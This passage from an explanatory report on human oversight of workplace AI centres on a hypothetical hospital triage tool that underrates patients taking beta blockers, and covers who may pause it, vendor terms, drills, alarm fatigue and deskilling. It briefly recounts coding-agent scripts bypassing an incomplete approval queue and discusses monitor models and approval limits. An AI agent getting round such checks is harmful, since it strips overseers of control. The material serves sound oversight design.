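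This right covers surveillance of staff, not the quality of the software's decisions, so the council couldn't use it to demand more accurate scores. In 2024 a Hamburg court allowed a company to let employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's consent, largely because the employer couldn't see what they did there. A triage tool that recorded which nurse overrode which score would need that consent. The council could withhold it until the hospital promised not to discipline nurses for their override rates, which would prevent the kind of pressure that NaviHealth's case managers described.

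Nurses' unions in the United States have bargained over clinical judgment. Some contracts negotiated by the California Nurses Association bar hospitals from using technology to limit a nurse's independent judgment, and nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026 won safeguards on AI in their new contracts. California law requires a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. Oregon law bars the use of the title "nurse" for software, which helps patients know whom they are dealing with but gives nurses no say over the software.

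Most of these protections cover only the right to override the tool. A nurse with such a contract can file a grievance if her manager orders her to follow a bad score, but the tool will still give the same score to the nurse on the next shift. A contract could do more by giving a joint committee of nurses and managers the override records and a right to written answers. The AI Act would allow this in Europe, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still permits collective agreements that favor workers more than the Act does.

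### A triage tool that underrates one group

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI tool gives each arriving patient an urgency level from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait). A nurse notices that three patients in two weeks were given a 4 and turned out to be seriously ill. All three took beta blockers, which slow the heart. The tool treats a fast pulse as a sign of danger, but these patients' pulses had stayed normal while they were bleeding internally or fighting an infection.

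Three cases are weak evidence. If 30% of seriously ill patients take beta blockers, the chance that three random ones all do is 2.7%, and she might have noticed any of a dozen other coincidences. But she also has a plausible explanation, and the hospital can check it cheaply. It could divide the authority to act like this:

| Decision | Who can make it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Override one patient's score | Any triage nurse | She types a short reason |
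| Take one group of patients off the tool, on her own ward | Any triage nurse | The nurse in charge tells the safety lead before the shift ends |
| Turn the tool off on one ward | The nurse in charge | The safety lead reviews the pause within 24 hours |
| Pause it for a group, or entirely, across the hospital | The safety lead on call, at any hour | The chief medical officer reviews the pause within two working days |
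| Restart it | The safety lead and a senior triage nurse, together | They tell all triage staff what changed |

A junior nurse can pause the tool for patients on beta blockers, but not for everyone, because the narrower pause costs much less. Suppose the department sees 200 patients a day, 10% of them take beta blockers, and triage by hand takes four extra minutes per patient. At $60 an hour, the narrow pause costs about $80 a day and the full one costs $800. If the nurse is right, the fault might cause one dangerous delay every 20 days. If the hospital values the harm of such a delay at $100,000, that averages $5,000 a day. The narrow pause is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1.6% chance that she is right, while the full pause requires more than a 16% chance.

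Whether to pause the tool on one ward or everywhere depends on the likely cause of the problem. If one ward's monitors were sending it bad readings, pausing it on that ward would be enough. But if the model handles beta blockers incorrectly, it will do so on every ward, so the safety lead should extend the pause to the whole hospital that day, without waiting for someone on another ward to notice the error.

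It's unclear whether a European hospital could comply with Article 26, once it applies, by pausing the tool for only one group. The article requires deployers to suspend use of "that system" and doesn't mention partial suspension. Regulators could clarify this in guidance, because a hospital may well keep using the tool for everyone if the only alternative is a full shutdown.

While the tool is off, nurses use the paper scale they used before. They also triage by hand anyone whose medication they don't know, such as an unconscious patient, because they might be taking beta blockers. The tool can keep scoring patients without displaying the scores, so that staff can study them later.

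The safety lead acknowledges the nurse's report the same day and answers it within three working days. That is enough time to pull the records of 200 seriously ill patients who took beta blockers and compare their scores with those of similar patients who didn't. If nobody answers in time, the pause stays in place and the question goes to the chief medical officer.

The check would be harder if the nurse suspected that the tool underrated an ethnic group, because European law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. Since July 2026, the European Union has let deployers use such data to look for bias when no other data will do, under strict safeguards, one of which forbids passing the data to anyone else. So the hospital would have to run the analysis itself and send the developer only the results.

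### Getting the developer to act

The safety lead, or a named deputy, also contacts the developer. One person should do this, because complaints from individual nurses could easily end up as separate help-desk tickets. The message should give the software version, the cases with identifying details removed, and the change the hospital wants.

The hospital has most influence before it signs the contract. It could ask for:

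- an engineer it can reach directly, who must reply within one working day;
- notice of every update, and the right to go back to the previous version;
- access to the inputs and scores for its own patients;
- a reduced fee while the tool is paused because of a fault;
- permission to discuss faults with other customers.

The last of these may matter most to a small hospital. A developer can ignore one customer out of 200, but not 40 who report the same fault. NIST also encourages organizations to share errors and near misses with others that use similar systems.

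If the developer refuses or takes months, the hospital can make its own system change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that organizations define where a system should operate, as well as where it technically can. The hospital could decide that the tool shouldn't score patients on beta blockers and have nurses assess them permanently. It could instead add a rule that raises these patients by one level. The rule saves nursing time, but if the developer later repairs the model without telling anyone, the hospital will correct the same fault twice and push other patients down the queue. A European hospital should also check that the change isn't so substantial that the hospital legally becomes the tool's developer.

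Before the restart, staff run the repaired version on old records. If it doesn't underrate the urgency of any of 300 past patients on beta blockers, the hospital can be 95% confident that it underrates fewer than about 1% of such patients. This works only if a doctor who hasn't seen the tool's scores decides how urgent each case was. Staff also have to test it on a sample of other patients, because a repair for one group can make the scores worse for another.

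### Testing the channel before it matters

All of this could exist on paper and still fail when somebody needs it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes building an approval queue to make certain actions by software agents wait for a person. When parts of the queue were missing, scripts bypassed it. Another of Jarmak's safeguards, meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, stopped working because one program wasn't installed.

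Jarmak recommends judging a human check by four conditions that other researchers proposed, though nobody has yet shown that they predict good oversight. Applied to the triage nurse, they are:

- she can actually change the patient's place in the queue;
- she can see the pulse and medication behind the score;
- she has enough time to disagree;
- she knows that looking for errors is part of her job.

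If she is responsible for oversight but fails one of these, Jarmak would have the organization either give her what she lacks or move the responsibility to someone who has it.

**Stop drills** test the first condition. The hospital picks a ward, tells the nurse in charge to turn the tool off, and times how long it takes for automatic scores to stop appearing and for everyone to switch to triaging by hand. The nurse should use her own login, because a demonstration by an administrator shows only that administrators can stop the tool. A drill on a quiet Tuesday morning can mislead, because on a Saturday night the hospital may lack the spare nurses and paper forms needed to triage by hand. The hospital should announce the first drills and have extra staff on hand so that the test doesn't endanger patients.

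**Planted concerns** test the rest of the route. A nurse working with the organizers reports a realistic fault, backed by made-up records in a test copy of the tool, and the organizers follow the report to see where it stops. Even if nine of ten planted concerns get through, the true rate could be as low as about 56%. The measured rate may also be too high if the organizers invent faults that are unusually easy to explain. Staff who know about the exercise may start to dismiss real concerns as tests. The hospital should tell people about each planted concern as soon as that test ends.

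Routine figures are cheaper to collect but easier to misread:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Time from report to pause | If nine pauses take five minutes and one takes six hours, the median is still five minutes. The clock also misses the weeks before anybody reported the fault. |
| Share of concerns answered | An automatic reply counts as an answer, and so does "working as intended". |
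| Share that led to a system change | Five changes from ten reports looks better than twelve from sixty, though the second ward fixed more faults. Managers can also raise the share by discouraging weak reports. |

The hospital therefore needs a figure that doesn't depend on what people report. It could audit old records for faults and count how many of them staff had already raised. If the audit found eight faults and nurses had reported only two of them, most concerns were failing at the first or second step, even if managers answered those two quickly.

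Interviews can show why. Jarmak suggests asking the people who use, review and own a system what they think happens after someone rejects its output, then comparing their answers with the records. For example, nurses may believe that their overrides retrain the tool, while the safety lead knows that nobody reads them. Those nurses would have good reason to think they had already reported the fault by overriding the tool.

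### Software acts faster than people can confer

A triage nurse has several minutes with each patient in which to raise a concern about the software, but some systems, such as Knight Capital's order router, leave staff far less time. A software agent that reschedules a hospital's appointments could cancel thousands before anyone read the first complaint.

The hospital can decide in advance who may stop the agent, so that nobody has to call a meeting first, and limit how much the agent can do before a person could react. If staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent, and the hospital can correct 50 wrong cancellations in a day, it should cap cancellations at 100 an hour. A second model can monitor the first and halt it within seconds, though it may miss the first model's faults if the two make similar mistakes.

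Such limits give up some of the speed that made the software worth buying, so they make most sense for actions that are hard to undo. Jarmak argues that irreversible actions, and those that could do widespread damage, should always need a person's approval, however good the software's record is. But approvals can take a lot of staff time. Jarmak cites a report that coding agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 proposed changes a week. If a careful review took 20 minutes, reviewing them all would take about eleven people working full time. If an organization assigned only three, they would probably approve changes without carefully reviewing them.

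### False alarms wear out attention

A hospital could set the tool to warn nurses whenever it might be underrating a patient. Suppose it underrates two of the day's 200 patients, and the warning goes off for 90% of underrated patients and 10% of the others. Nurses would get about 22 warnings a day, fewer than two of them correct. A stricter warning that went off for 75% of underrated patients and 2% of the others would produce between five and six a day. If tired nurses acted on half of the more sensitive warnings and 90% of the stricter ones, they would respond to 1.35 underrated patients a day with the stricter warning and only 0.9 with the more sensitive one.

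Fewer warnings help only if people check the ones they get. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people checked an AI's output more carefully when checking took less effort or when mistakes had worse consequences. A nurse could check a warning in seconds if it showed the pulse beside the medication list, but would have to search the record if it showed only "low confidence".

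An organization can also interrupt people when they would otherwise agree with the AI, for example by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such interruptions on 199 people. The interruptions reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers, but explanations did not. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so a hospital that judged its safeguards by staff satisfaction would probably drop the ones that worked. If it interrupted nurses for every patient, though, they would soon type anything to get past the screen.

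### Staff who lose their skills stop noticing errors

The nurse recognized the fault because she knew what a seriously ill patient looks like. A colleague who trained after the tool arrived may never have learned this, and experienced staff can lose the skill too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors at four Polish centers found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the centers adopted an AI aid and 22.4% of the time afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same months, so the aid may not explain the whole drop. But if skill does fade that quickly, the paper scale is a much weaker fallback than it seems.

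Regular shifts without the tool would keep nurses in practice, but would put patients at risk if the tool is better than the nurses are on most patients. A safer method is to have the nurse rate one patient in ten before the tool's score appears, then use whichever rating is more urgent. In a department with 200 patients a day, that gives about 600 independent ratings a month, including around 60 for patients on beta blockers. If nurses consistently rated those patients as more urgent than the tool did, the safety lead could see the pattern without waiting for anyone to report it.

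As the software improves, a growing share of overrides will be mistakes, and managers may want to stop training staff to override it. They should first check what happened to patients after nurses changed their scores. A nurse who is less accurate than the software on average can still be right about the patients whose scores she changes, because she can see that a man is gray and sweating when the software has only his pulse.
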